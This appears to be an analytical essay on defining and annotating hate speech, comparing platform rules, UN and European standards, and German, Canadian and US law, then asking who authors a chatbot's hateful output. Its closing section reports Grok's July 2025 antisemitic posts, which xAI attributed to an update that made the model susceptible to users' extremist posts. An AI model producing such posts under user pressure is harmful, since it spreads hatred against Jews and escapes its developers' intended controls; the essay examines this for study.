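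**Age.** The Gab types omit age, perhaps because nearly everyone who is young expects to be old, and jokes about generations are common and mostly harmless. The agents' draft does count a post that calls an entire generation worthless parasites. Leaving age out completely can have strange effects when a text names two characteristics. Facebook's internal rules, which leaked in 2017, protected white men but not Black children, because a subgroup qualified only if every characteristic in its description was on the list, and the list included race and sex but not age. Meta now protects age when a text mentions it together with another protected characteristic, which avoids that result.

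**Sex and gender identity.** "Gender" can mean women and men, or it can include transgender people, as it does in the Gab manual. The Gab gender label alone therefore doesn't separate attacks on women from attacks on trans people. YouTube now lists sex, gender and sexual orientation, so trans people may still be covered under gender, but a reader has to infer it. Tubefilter reports that YouTube also removed an example of hate speech that described a protected group's status as a mental illness in need of a cure.

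Listing gender identity establishes that trans people can be targets, but it doesn't settle which statements attack them. The agents' draft gives a flat statement that trans women are men as an example of hate. Many trans people would agree that it is hateful, because it denies who they are. Someone who believes that sex alone determines who is a woman will see it as a claim about what the word "woman" means, so annotators still need a rule for this statement.

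### Attacks on dominant groups

People disagree about whether a post calling men subhuman counts in the same way as one calling women subhuman. Discussions of this question often treat "protected characteristics" and "protected groups" as interchangeable. Everyone has a race, so a rule against attacks based on race covers majorities unless it makes an exception. "Protected groups" often means minorities, and Bäumler and colleagues use it that way when they describe the disagreement over whether any group can be a target. Even lists of protected characteristics can include one-sided entries. YouTube, for example, protects veterans but not people who never served.

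The Gab manual mostly applies the same rules to dominant and marginalized groups. Its examples of target types include attacks on men and on Christians, so the post about men would count. But its dignity label also covers text that reduces the power of marginalized groups, and it has no equivalent for dominant ones. That provision could cover a post arguing that women should have less say in politics, but not the same post about men.

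People who favor treating all groups equally usually argue that someone abused for belonging to a group has done nothing to earn it, whatever the group's average income. If the wrong is holding membership against a person, then two sentences that differ only in the name of the group deserve the same label. The rule is also practical, because a group's vulnerability can depend on the country, and an annotator may not know which country an anonymous post is about. Christians, for example, are the majority in Brazil and a vulnerable minority in Pakistan.

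The usual reply is that identical words can affect groups differently. "Send them back" may terrify a family whose right to stay is insecure, but it is unlikely to worry people whose own group runs the immigration service. A rule based only on wording treats the two cases as equal, even though the people hearing the words know they aren't.

According to the argument from historical disadvantage, an attack on a group that has faced exclusion adds to the discrimination its members already face, and they may have good reason to think that worse will follow. The subordination account includes this disadvantage in its definition of hate speech. A symmetrical rule, which protects majorities and minorities alike, may also penalize minority members who complain in angry, sweeping terms about how the majority has treated them.

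These are good reasons to treat some attacks as more serious, but not to exclude attacks on dominant groups from the definition. If classmates abuse the only white pupil in a class for being white, the position of white people in the country as a whole gives her little protection. Groups also gain and lose power, and people can disagree about which group was disadvantaged, as the Rwandan case shows.

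It seems best for annotators to apply the same test to every group and record which group the text attacks. Researchers who think disadvantage matters can then give more weight to attacks on disadvantaged groups. If annotators discard attacks on majorities, nobody can recover them from the labels.

### Criticizing a belief and attacking believers

Most definitions are meant to allow criticism of ideas. Meta prohibits attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions". One optional clause in the definitions that Melis and colleagues assembled excludes even offensive attacks on a person's ideas, opinions or personality. So "religion R's teaching on divorce is cruel" criticizes a doctrine, while "followers of R are cruel" attacks people.

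Writers can easily blur the line between criticizing a religion and attacking its followers. "R has no place in this country" mentions only a religion, but a country cannot remove a religion without acting against the people who practice it. "R orders its followers to kill outsiders" is a claim about doctrine that could be true or false, but it also invites readers to fear every follower. A useful test is whether the text blames people for a doctrine or policy even if they don't support it. A post demanding that every follower of R be dismissed from teaching does this, even if most of the post is about theology.

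States raise the same difficulty, and the best-known dispute is over the definition of antisemitism adopted in 2016 by the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA), an intergovernmental body. The definition describes antisemitism as a perception of Jews that may take the form of hatred. Eleven examples follow, and most mention Israel. Some are fairly uncontroversial, such as holding Jews collectively responsible for what Israel does. Critics object mainly to listing others, such as claiming that the existence of a State of Israel is a racist endeavor, or applying double standards to the country.

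Supporters of the IHRA definition argue that people often express hostility to Jews by talking about Israel, and that a definition limited to open attacks on Jews would not cover this. They also think that denying only Jews a right to self-determination is discriminatory. They point out that the IHRA text exempts criticism of Israel that is similar to criticism of any other country.

Critics reply that the examples turn a political position into evidence of prejudice. A Palestinian whose family lost its home in 1948 may call the founding of Israel racist because of what happened to them, without any hostility to Jews as such. The double-standards example is hard to apply because activists routinely concentrate on one country. Kenneth Stern, a lead drafter of the earlier text that IHRA adapted, has objected to using it to police campus speech, saying it was written to help monitors collect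 data.

The Jerusalem Declaration on Antisemitism, which a group of scholars published in 2021 as an alternative, defines antisemitism as discrimination, prejudice, hostility or violence against Jews as Jews. Three statements show how far the two texts differ:

| Statement | IHRA definition | Jerusalem Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| An Israeli military operation was a crime | Not antisemitic if the writer judges other countries similarly | Not antisemitic in itself |
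| Jews abroad should answer for that operation | Antisemitic | Antisemitic |
| The State of Israel is a racist endeavor | Could be antisemitic, depending on context | Not antisemitic in itself |

The disagreement is narrower than the public argument suggests, but the third statement is common, and a labeling guide has to deal with it. The phrase "as Jews" fits better with the distinction between people and institutions that other hate speech definitions use. But a writer who means "Jews" can write "Zionists", and an annotator may not be able to tell. The IHRA text doesn't solve this either. Its examples are things that could be antisemitic given the overall context, so an annotator who flags every sentence that matches one is misapplying it.

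### Attacks on one person

Attacking an individual because of their group can also be hateful. For example, a post might read, "Of course the mayor stole the money. What do you expect from someone in group G?" The first sentence accuses a politician of a crime, and the accusation might be true. The second blames the crime on the mayor's membership in G, so it also attacks everyone else in G. Under the Gab manual, the second sentence would make the post hate-based rhetoric, but the first alone would not, whatever the mayor's background.

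The writer may also be wrong about which group a person belongs to, as when a stranger mistakes a Sikh man for a Muslim and abuses him for it. The words "real or attributed" in the Council of Europe definition cover him, as does the fuller description of a target in Melis and colleagues, which includes people thought to be members of the group.

Platforms may classify such attacks as something other than hate speech. In a guide to its rules, YouTube distinguishes hate speech from harassment by the intended target, and classifies threats and insults against identifiable individuals as harassment, even when they concern a protected attribute. Yet its hate speech policy covers hatred against "individuals or groups". The post about the mayor could fall under either rule, so a count of videos removed for hate speech may leave out some attacks that the Gab annotators would have included.

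## How severe and how explicit the text must be

Posts that attack the same group can differ greatly in severity. "People in group G are bad neighbors" is a prejudiced remark, while "Let's burn G out of their homes tonight" calls for a crime. A researcher measuring hostility toward G may count both. Criminal laws cover the second and usually not the first, but lawmakers and courts have set very different thresholds for statements that fall between them.

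### A scale of acts

The acts that definitions of hate speech cover form a rough scale, from mildest to most severe:

| Act | Example |
|---|---|
| Negative generalization | "People in group G are bad neighbors." |
| Insult | "People in group G are disgusting." |
| Dehumanization | "Group G are vermin." |
| Advocacy of exclusion | "Landlords should refuse to rent to group G." |
| Threat | "If a G family moves in here, I'll burn their house down." |
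| Incitement to violence | "Go over there tonight and beat them." |

The order is only a rough guide to harm. G may suffer more if a hundred landlords follow the advice in the fourth row than if someone makes a threat that nobody believes. A text can also combine several acts, like the post that called homeless people vermin and urged residents to drive them out.

Explicitness is separate from severity. "Somebody should pay the new family a visit" can incite violence without using a violent word, while the remark about bad neighbors is explicit but mild. Legal standards also add conditions unrelated to wording, such as audience size or the speaker's intent.

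### International standards

The main treaty rule, Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires states to prohibit people from promoting hatred based on nationality, race or religion when this amounts to "incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence". An insult that doesn't urge anyone to do anything falls outside the rule, however hateful it is. Incitement to discrimination is enough, even without incitement to violence.

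The article leaves open how serious the incitement must be. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts adopted at a workshop that the UN human rights office held in Morocco, proposes six factors for criminal cases:

- context, meaning the social and political situation at the time
- the speaker's "position or status", especially in the eyes of the audience
- intent, for which negligence and recklessness "are not sufficient"
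- content or form, including how "provocative and direct" the speech was
- extent, including the size of the audience and whether it had the means to act
- likelihood, meaning "a reasonable probability" that the speech would lead to action against the group

A general who calls for attacks on G over the radio during ethnic clashes probably meets all six factors. A teenager who posts the same words to a dozen followers in a peaceful town probably doesn't, because of who is speaking, how few people see the post and how unlikely they are to act on it. According to Faith4Rights' *One-pager on "incitement to hatred"* (2022), a statement must satisfy every factor to be a crime, so the teenager's post probably wouldn't be one, however severe its content.

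The test is meant to apply the treaty, but it seems to exclude propaganda that only makes people detest G, which the treaty's wording seems to cover. Article 20(2) covers incitement to hostility, and the Rabat Plan borrows a definition of "hostility" as an intense and irrational emotion. Yet the test's likelihood factor requires that the speech would probably produce "actual action".

There are still good reasons for a high threshold. The experts at Rabat found that authorities often fail to prosecute serious incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. A UN Special Rapporteur, in a report that the Carter Center quotes, told states to "resist criminalizing such speech except in the gravest situations".

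The UN's guidance on its hate speech strategy distinguishes three levels of severity. States must prohibit the most serious expression, may restrict some less serious expression under strict conditions, and must leave the rest lawful. The strategy's definition of hate speech covers all three levels because it includes "pejorative or discriminatory language". UN officials can therefore call a post hate speech and insist that no government may ban it, without contradicting themselves.

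The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16* (2022) uses a similar structure. Its definition covers expression that serves to "incite, promote, spread or justify violence, hatred or discrimination", or that "denigrates" people for their characteristics. Authorities then decide whether criminal law, civil law or no legal penalty is appropriate. They consider factors close to Rabat's, plus the characteristics of the targeted group. But they should also consider "the interplay between them", so a very large audience might make up for weaker evidence of intent. Under the Rabat test, as Faith4Rights describes it, nothing can make up for a missing factor.

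The European Union's *Council Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA* (2008) requires member states to punish as a crime "publicly inciting to violence or hatred" against groups defined by race, color, religion, descent or origin, when it is intentional. Inciting hatred is enough, even if the speaker proposes no action. Member states may narrow the offense to conduct that is likely to disturb public order or is "threatening, abusive or insulting".

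### National laws

Section 130 of the German Criminal Code covers people who incite hatred against a group or call for "violent or arbitrary measures" against it. It also covers anyone who attacks human dignity by "insulting, maliciously maligning or defaming" the group. In each case the speech must be suited to disturbing the public peace, though no disturbance has to follow. According to a 2026 Bundestag paper, the target must also be part of the population within Germany, so the provision does not cover attacks on people who live only abroad.

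Canadian criminal law punishes anyone who "wilfully promotes hatred" against an identifiable group, except in private conversation. The Supreme Court upheld this offense 4–3 in *R. v. Keegstra* (1990), the case of an Alberta schoolteacher who taught his pupils antisemitic conspiracy theories. The majority interpreted hatred as an extreme emotion associated with vilification and detestation. It also held that promotion is willful only if the speaker means to promote hatred or is practically certain of doing so.

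*Saskatchewan (Human Rights Commission) v. Whatcott* (2013) concerned a provincial human rights code, a civil law that doesn't require intent. The code prohibited publications that exposed people to hatred, ridiculed them, belittled them or affronted their dignity. The court upheld the ban on exposing people to hatred and struck out the other three, so the code no longer covered ordinary insults, only the more extreme attacks on the scale above. The court also told judges to ask how a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would see the publication.

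In the United States, *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) protects nearly everything on the scale. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of possible revenge at a filmed rally. It held that a state may punish advocacy only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and "likely to incite or produce such action". Real threats are punishable under a separate doctrine. The United States joined the Covenant with a reservation to Article 20 because the ban it requires would restrict speech that the US constitution protects.

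The standards fall roughly as follows on the scale. Threats are left out because most countries punish them under other laws.

| Standard | Mildest act it usually covers | Main further condition |
|---|---|---|
| UN strategy definition | Negative generalization | None, since it imposes no penalty |
| Council of Europe definition | Negative generalization that denigrates | None for the definition itself |
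| German section 130 | Insult that attacks human dignity | Suited to disturbing the public peace |
| EU Framework Decision | Dehumanization that incites hatred | Public and intentional |
| Canadian criminal offense | Dehumanization that promotes hatred | Willful |
| Article 20(2) with the Rabat test | Advocacy of exclusion | All six factors |
| *Brandenburg* | Incitement to violence or another crime | Intended, imminent and likely |

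These placements are approximate. A long article of negative generalizations can promote hatred more effectively than one crude comparison to an animal, and a Canadian court could convict the article's author even if the article contained no dehumanizing words.

### Changes in Canada and Germany in 2025 and 2026

The Parliament of Canada's *Combatting Hate Act* (2026) added a definition of hatred to the country's criminal code. The government introduced the bill in September 2025, and it received royal assent on June 18, 2026. It took effect on July 18, as Religion Clause's *Canada Enacts New Hate Crime Law* (2026) reported it would.

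Critics feared that the original wording, which referred to "detestation or vilification", would lower the threshold. According to the Catholic Herald (2026), the final version clarifies that the vilification or detestation must be extreme. The Act describes hatred as an intense and extreme emotion with a clear link to "vilification and detestation". This is essentially the wording of *Keegstra*, so the definition mostly makes existing case law easier to find. The Act adds that a statement doesn't promote hatred "solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends".

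The same definition now also applies to a new hate crime offense, which covers any federal offense motivated by hatred. In the speech offense, the speaker tries to spread hatred, while in the hate crime offense, hatred is the offender's motive. A person who vandalizes a temple out of mild contempt for its worshippers may not have committed a hate crime under this Act, because contempt can fall short of the extreme emotion the definition requires.

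Parliament also removed a defense for good-faith opinions on religious subjects or texts. A House of Commons committee added the repeal in December 2025, according to the Evangelical Fellowship of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2025). The Fellowship also says the bill ends the need for the Attorney General's consent to hate propaganda charges, but the final Act requires that consent for the willful promotion of hatred. This requirement prevents a local prosecutor from bringing a doubtful speech case alone.

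In Germany, the debate has covered both the scope of the offense and the consequences of a conviction. A draft bill, *RefE Schutz des Gemeinwesens* (2026), would let courts temporarily bar people from standing for election if they are sentenced to at least six months in prison under section 130. The bill was still under discussion in July 2026. In *Meinungsfreiheit schützen*, a parliamentary motion from the right-wing party AfD, Peterka, Brandner and colleagues (2026) asked the government to justify the proposal.

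According to the motion, the authorities also apply section 130 inconsistently across the German states, and early house searches may deter people from lawful political speech. Nobody systematically records the searches, as the motion acknowledges, so it offers no evidence of how common they are. Better records would be useful whatever one thinks of the law. The voting proposal would make mistakes more serious, since a court that misreads an ambiguous campaign speech could remove the speaker as a candidate as well as punish them.

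### One sentence under three laws

Suppose a man posts on a public local forum with 300 readers, "Group G are parasites, and landlords in this town should stop renting to them." G is a religious minority in the country, and nobody acts on the post.

In Germany, he has probably committed an offense. Calling a group parasites is a strong example of maligning it in a way that attacks its members' dignity, and a court might regard a general refusal of housing as an arbitrary measure. The prosecution would have to show that the post was suited to disturbing the public peace, but not that it had actually done so.

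The result in Canada is less certain. The statement is public, G is an identifiable group, and "parasites" is the kind of vilification the courts have in mind. But the prosecution must also prove that the man set out to promote hatred or was practically certain that he would. That may be difficult if he convincingly says he only wanted to keep G off his own street. A civil complaint under Saskatchewan's code wouldn't require proof of intent.

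The US Constitution protects the post. Landlords who refuse tenants because of their religion generally break federal housing law, so the man is advocating lawless action, but he isn't urging anyone to act immediately. If he had instead shouted "Get them out now" at a crowd already breaking a G family's windows, his words would probably have met the *Brandenburg* test for incitement.

The German result depends mainly on the words and their setting, the Canadian one on what the man was trying to do, and the American one on what was about to happen. An annotator who sees only the sentence has most of the evidence needed for the German result, some for the Canadian and almost none for the American. Anyone labeling posts "illegal hate speech" would therefore need to specify a country and often find out much more about each post.

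### Hostility by implication

People dispute whether definitions used in research, moderation and law should cover texts that attack a group without open hostility. Free-expression objections are strongest when a label leads to punishment or deletion and weaker when a researcher is only counting posts, though a count can later become the basis for a filter.

The argument for including implicit hate is that writers can otherwise avoid any rule by switching to irony or code. The noose in Matsuda's example contains no words, but a Black worker is likely to understand it. The Canadian Act now makes it an offense to willfully promote hatred by displaying certain symbols in public, including the noose and Nazi symbols. It exempts displays for legitimate purposes such as journalism, education and art.

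The objection is that the reader supplies part of the meaning and may get it wrong. The neighborhood post from the first section could be a coded call to keep G out, or the writer may have thoughtlessly repeated something they heard about house prices. Germany's Constitutional Court requires courts to give convincing reasons for rejecting the interpretations that would make an ambiguous statement lawful before they convict someone for it.

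German law also limits what courts can infer from an implied call to violence. According to the Bundestag paper, denying Israel's right to exist typically implies the violent abolition of the state, but this implication isn't specific enough for the separate offense of publicly urging a crime. That limit is sensible in criminal law, because speakers should be able to tell in advance what is forbidden. A research definition can be less strict, provided that annotators record which implied meaning they found. Otherwise two annotators may both label the neighborhood post hateful while reading different claims into it.

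### Discriminatory policy proposals

A proposal such as "Parliament should bar members of group G from teaching" advocates exclusion, even though it contains no insult and relies only on the legal process. Its polite tone is a poor reason to treat it as harmless, because the law would exclude every G teacher, while a bigoted headteacher could exclude only a few.

The free-expression objection is especially strong here because voters in a democracy decide what the law should be, and they can't do that if existing law forbids them to propose alternatives. Ordinary policies also routinely distinguish between groups, as immigration rules do between citizens of different countries.

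In *Féret v. Belgium* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a party leader who had distributed election leaflets that proposed sending unemployed non-Europeans home and presented immigrants as criminals. Belgian courts had convicted him of inciting discrimination and barred him from standing for office for ten years. The European court ruled by four votes to three that this did not violate his freedom of expression. The close vote is understandable, since the leaflets combined policies that a party may normally advocate with stereotypes about the people those policies would affect.

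Annotators can assess a proposal partly by what it would take away and why. "Issue fewer work visas next year" would change a general rule, even if people from G's country are among those affected. "Citizens who belong to G should lose the vote" would take an existing right from people because of their group. A definition can include the second without the first. Many proposals fall between these two, such as a ban on new temples for religion R. In that case, an annotator would have to consider whether the same rule would apply to other religions.

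### Religious condemnation

Many gay people, especially teenagers from religious families, would take the warning from Brown's preacher to mean that they are worse than other people because of who they are. If a secular writer called them depraved, the remark would at least count as possible hate-based rhetoric under most definitions. Exempting the preacher makes the source of the belief matter more than its effect.

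Believers reply that the doctrine is about conduct and salvation, and that they hold it without hatred. They can also point to the Rabat Plan, which urges states to repeal blasphemy laws because religious freedom doesn't include a right to have a religion that is "free from criticism or ridicule". If people may ridicule a religion, it would be odd to forbid its followers to state their moral views.

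*Whatcott* takes a middle position. The case concerned four flyers by a Christian activist who opposed homosexuality. The court reasoned that an attack on same-sex relations can easily be an attack on gay people, so attacking conduct isn't always different from attacking people. But it upheld the complaint against only the two flyers that portrayed gay men as a danger to children. It rejected the complaint against the other two because repugnant ideas weren't enough to justify it.

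The repeal of Canada's religious defense has revived the dispute. The Catholic Herald reports fears that quoting passages from Leviticus or Romans could now lead to prosecution, depending on the context and commentary. The final Act's clarification about religious statements protects them only if the speaker doesn't willfully promote hatred, and without willful promotion there was no offense anyway. The defense may not have mattered much either, since the majority in *Keegstra* thought that people who intend to promote hatred would rarely be speaking in good faith. The repeal is therefore more likely to make cautious preachers avoid the subject than to produce many convictions, though their silence would still be a real loss to free expression.

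The most useful distinction for annotation is between stating a doctrine and adding a claim or demand about the people it condemns. "Our church teaches that this is a sin" states a doctrine, while "These people prey on children" makes a factual accusation against a group, even with scripture quoted beside it.

### Selective statistics

Accurate numbers can also support an attack. Consider an invented town where the police have these figures for theft:

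| | Group G | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Residents aged 15 to 30 | 2,000 | 18,000 |
| Theft convictions, all of people aged 15 to 30 | 20 | 180 |
| Convictions per 1,000 residents | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Convictions per 1,000 residents aged 15 to 30 | 10 | 10 |

A leaflet could truthfully state that G makes up 5% of the town and 10% of its convicted thieves. It could leave out that G is younger than the rest of the town, that young people in G are no more likely to have a theft conviction than others their age, and that 99.6% of G have no such conviction. A reader who sees only the first two numbers may well conclude that members of G are thieves by nature.

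The case against counting selective statistics as hate-based rhetoric is that all statistics are selective, and a rule against unwelcome ones would deter people from studying real differences. A criminologist needs to be able to publish the crude rates, and a resident who repeats them may not know about the age difference. Annotators usually don't know about it either, so they could need data they haven't been given to label the leaflet correctly.

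In Canadian law, truth is a defense to the criminal charge of promoting hatred. In *Whatcott*, however, the court held that true statements can still violate the civil rule if someone presents them in a way that exposes a group to hatred. The civil approach makes more sense for labeling, because when a hateful text cites an accurate statistic, the hateful part is usually the conclusion it draws. "Group G has twice the conviction rate" shouldn't count as hateful by itself, but adding "because stealing is in their blood" should make it count, even if the rate is correct.

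### Denial of atrocities

On one view, genocide denial attacks a living group even when it is phrased as a claim about history. Holocaust denial, for example, usually implies that survivors and their families invented the murders, often for money or political advantage, and so it accuses Jews of a vast conspiracy. It can also make another genocide easier to defend.

German law punishes people who publicly approve of, deny or downplay the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. Canada has a separate offense of willfully promoting antisemitism by condoning, denying or downplaying the Holocaust. The EU Framework Decision also covers other genocides, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but only if the denial is "likely to incite to violence or hatred". It lets member states limit the offense of denial to crimes established by a final court decision.

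The free-expression argument against denial laws is that governments shouldn't use criminal law to decide historical questions. A state with that power can also punish true accounts that embarrass it. The UN Human Rights Committee has taken this view of laws that penalize opinions about historical facts, and the guidance on the UN strategy lists denial among the kinds of speech that states should leave lawful unless it amounts to incitement. Limiting the offense to denial of crimes established by a court addresses part of this concern, but courts have never tried many of the worst atrocities.

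In *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Turkish politician whom Swiss courts had convicted for calling the Armenian genocide an international lie. The court considered that his speeches hadn't stirred up hatred of Armenians and that Switzerland had no urgent need to punish him. It treated Holocaust denial differently because it regarded such denial as inherently antisemitic in countries that had experienced the Nazi crimes. Many Armenians found this distinction hard to accept, since the memory of their families' deaths seemed to receive less protection.

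The court's reasoning makes sense for punishment, where the likely consequences in a particular country matter. It works less well for describing what a text does, because a claim that the survivors made everything up accuses them of lying in any country. A labeling guide could separate disputes about the number of deaths, or about whether "genocide" is the correct legal term, from claims that the victims' group fabricated the killings. Claims of fabrication attack the group directly, and annotators can recognize them without settling any open historical question.

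## Intent and authorship when a model writes the text

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether an apartment block is a good place to live, and the reply includes the sentence "Group G are parasites." If a person had posted that sentence, a Canadian criminal court would ask whether they meant to promote hatred. When a chatbot writes it, it is unclear whose intent the court could examine. Philosophers dispute whether a model can intend anything, the user only wanted to know about the apartments, and nobody at the company saw the sentence before the user did.

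Many definitions of hate speech depend on what the writer intended. The Gab manual, for example, counts a slur only if the writer uses it to wound. An annotator who applies such a rule literally to a chatbot's output must either conclude that none of it can qualify, because nobody intended it, or imagine an intention and label that.

Whether a model has intentions is a separate question from who is responsible for its text. A company may be responsible for a sentence that nobody intended, much as a restaurant is responsible for spoiled food it served by accident.

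### Locution, illocution and perlocution

Austin distinguished between the words people say, what they do in saying them, and what their words bring about. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these three parts with the question "Can you pass the salt?" The locution is the words in that order, the illocution is a request, and the perlocution is whatever happens as a result, such as someone passing the salt, or passing the pepper by mistake.

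A speaker can also use the same words to perform different illocutions. "There's a G family at number 12" is useful information for a delivery driver and a tip-off to a gang looking for someone to attack. On many traditional accounts, the speaker's intention distinguishes the two.

Speech-act terms are easy to apply to a chatbot if we assume that a model can make assertions. *The Polite Liar* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells a user a meeting is at 3 PM without access to a calendar. The locution is the sentence, the illocution is an assertion that implies knowledge, and the perlocution is the user's reliance on it.

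### Model outputs as speech acts

Corvi and colleagues at Microsoft Research apply the scheme to representational harms, which arise when a system portrays social groups unfavorably or fails to recognize them. They treat what the system does as an illocutionary act and the harm as its perlocutionary effect. They focus mainly on outputs that help entrench harmful social hierarchies, which give some groups more power, status or opportunity than others.

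They define three types of act that have this effect. The examples below adapt theirs:

| Act | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyping | Presents a group's members as alike and different from other people, and implies that the trait is a mark of genuine membership | "Men in group G are not very masculine." |
| Demeaning | Disempowers a group by presenting it as different from others, without making the trait a mark of membership | "Obviously people in group G are messed up." |
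| Erasure | Disempowers a group by ignoring differences that matter socially | "There's no such thing as group G." |

Stereotyping is hard to distinguish from demeaning. "Group G are greedy" presents the group's members as alike and as different from other people, but it's hard to tell whether the writer thinks a generous member would be less truly a G. The paper divides the three types into 36 narrower patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or threatening to exclude it, and annotators may find these easier to work with.

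The framework also covers more than hate-based rhetoric. It includes neutral and flattering stereotypes, and it classifies a remark that a group is "so brave" as demeaning because the remark reduces people to one trait. It classifies calls to keep a group out as erasure, while the Gab manual classifies calls for exclusion as violence. Anyone using the framework's patterns to measure hate would have to choose among them.

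In their case study, Corvi and colleagues use the framework to sort three earlier lists of representational harms. Chien and Danks (2024) listed only effects on people, such as stress and changes in how they understand their own identity. Blodgett (2021) mixed effects with behaviors. One item on Blodgett's list, people's reduced ability to take part in public debate, is an effect that researchers would have to measure by studying people over time, not by reading outputs. Another item, "alienation", means denying that socially meaningful categories are relevant, and Corvi and colleagues reclassify it as a pattern of erasure.

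Katzman and colleagues (2023), who studied systems that label images, argued that denying people the opportunity to identify themselves can lead to representational harms. Corvi and colleagues reverse the relationship. When a system labels a stranger's photograph with a gender, the label itself takes away the person's chance to say what their gender is. This account is clearer, but it is purely conceptual and doesn't test whether annotators would agree more often using the framework.

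Corvi and colleagues rely on uptake, Austin's term for the hearer's recognition of what an utterance is doing, and refuse to attribute intentions to models. A person reading a chatbot's reply infers a purpose from the ordinary conventions of language, just as they would with a human writer, and the output's meaning depends on that inference.

This gives annotators something to assess, but readers can infer different purposes from the same reply. The paper also holds that a reply entrenches a hierarchy at the moment a system generates it, but it is hard to see how a reply that nobody reads could entrench anything. It is more plausible that statements of this type tend to entrench a hierarchy when people read them.

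### Can a model assert or insult?

Words can have a meaning that their producer didn't intend. Stone and Stojnić (2026) argue for this in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* with the case of a doctor who mistakenly texts a nurse, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," a message meant for a child with a school exam. The nurse tests a patient and can fairly claim to have followed instructions, because that is what the words meant.

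Stone and Stojnić hold that a sentence has its ordinary meaning if the process that produced it is connected in the right way to how people use the words. They think a language model has this connection, unlike waves that happen to trace "Spain" in the sand. So if a model outputs "Group G are vermin", the sentence means that group G are vermin. They deliberately leave aside whether the model has thereby insulted anyone.

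Williams and Bayne (2024) address part of that question in *Chatting with Bots* by asking whether chatbots can make assertions. There are good reasons to think they can. Developers train chatbots to be informative, users can tell a chatbot's factual answers from its fiction, and chatbots often defend or retract what they have stated. But critics argue that an assertion requires understanding, beliefs and intentions, some grasp of what the listener thinks, and a proper relation to the norms of asserting.

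Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn give one version of the argument from norms. They imagine a thermometer that recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings. It responds to complaints, but it makes no assertions, because losing people's trust isn't bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think the same is true of current chatbots.

Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters". They compare a chatbot to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day. The toddler is doing something like asserting but doesn't yet have all the abilities involved. Their evidence on what models understand dates from 2024, and models have since become far more capable. This progress weakens the objections about understanding more than it weakens Butlin and Viebahn's objection, since a system could answer every question correctly and still have nothing to lose.

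The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) reports that most of the literature argues the opposite, though some of it makes an exception for assertions.

People can insult others without meaning to, for example by using an outdated word for a disability that they believe is still polite. The target can reasonably call this an insult and forgive it because it was unintentional. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs?* argues instead that insulting someone involves an intention to cause emotional or social harm, so a slur from a model only repeats a pattern. The essay's second part accepts that people may legitimately take offense at a model's slurs, and directs the offense at the institutions that shaped the model.

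### Four candidates for the speaker

The model is the obvious candidate for authorship, since it produced the words. Löhr (2025) argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that assertions, promises and orders always create commitments between speaker and hearer, and that the commitments created by a chatbot's words seem to belong to the chatbot. But a chatbot can do little to honor a commitment, and if it has no interests, neither blame nor a fine would mean anything to it. For Löhr, this means either that chatbots don't really speak or that people need a broader notion of responsibility.

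The user is a better candidate when they asked for the text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a hateful leaflet and hands it out is a speaker in the ordinary sense, using the chatbot as a writing tool. But *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) classifies prompts as directives, the class of speech acts that includes requests, and requesting a statement isn't the same as making it. The user who asked about apartments didn't even request the remark about group G.

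The case for treating the developer as the author starts from an example by Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his young daughter to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is his. Similarly, a company trains a chatbot, gives it instructions and releases it to the public. Williams and Bayne object that the father knows what his daughter will ask for, while nobody at the company chose or approved any particular reply.

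Holdier and Weirich partly avoid this objection in *AI Romance and Misogyny*, a study of companion apps. They compare the apps to a stoplight, which can't speak but issues commands on behalf of a transport authority. They hold designers responsible mainly for the features they built in, such as a partner who can never refuse the user, and less for individual replies. This division is sensible, but it makes the developer the author of a general message and leaves open who authored a stray sentence.

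Perhaps, then, nobody is the speaker. Some philosophers think users engage in a kind of make-believe when they talk with chatbots, as children do when they treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. This may be right as metaphysics, but it would have absurd results in a definition of hate speech. A company that posted a racist slogan would break the rules if it had written the slogan itself, but not if a model had generated it.

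### Grok's posts in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of Musk's social network X. In July 2025 it made several antisemitic posts, including some that praised Adolf Hitler (AP News, *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, 2025). *Chatbot Grok Doesn’t Glitch—It Reflects X* (Beacken and Becker, 2025) also lists a call for a second Holocaust among Grok's posts.

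xAI blamed a software update. According to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 and unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The company said that the underlying language model was not the cause, and that for 16 hours the update had made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including extremist ones. Musk gave a different emphasis, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

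If the model was the speaker, the posts are weak evidence that it had any settled attitude toward Jews, because by xAI's account a change of instructions was enough to produce them. Musk's remark implicates the users, and some of them may well have been trying to provoke Grok. But users had presumably tried that before July 7, so their behavior doesn't explain why the posts followed the update. Beacken and Becker argue that Grok reproduced antisemitic ideas already circulating on X and elsewhere online, which would spread authorship more widely. The content may have come from there, but the people who wrote the original posts didn't choose to have Grok repeat them.

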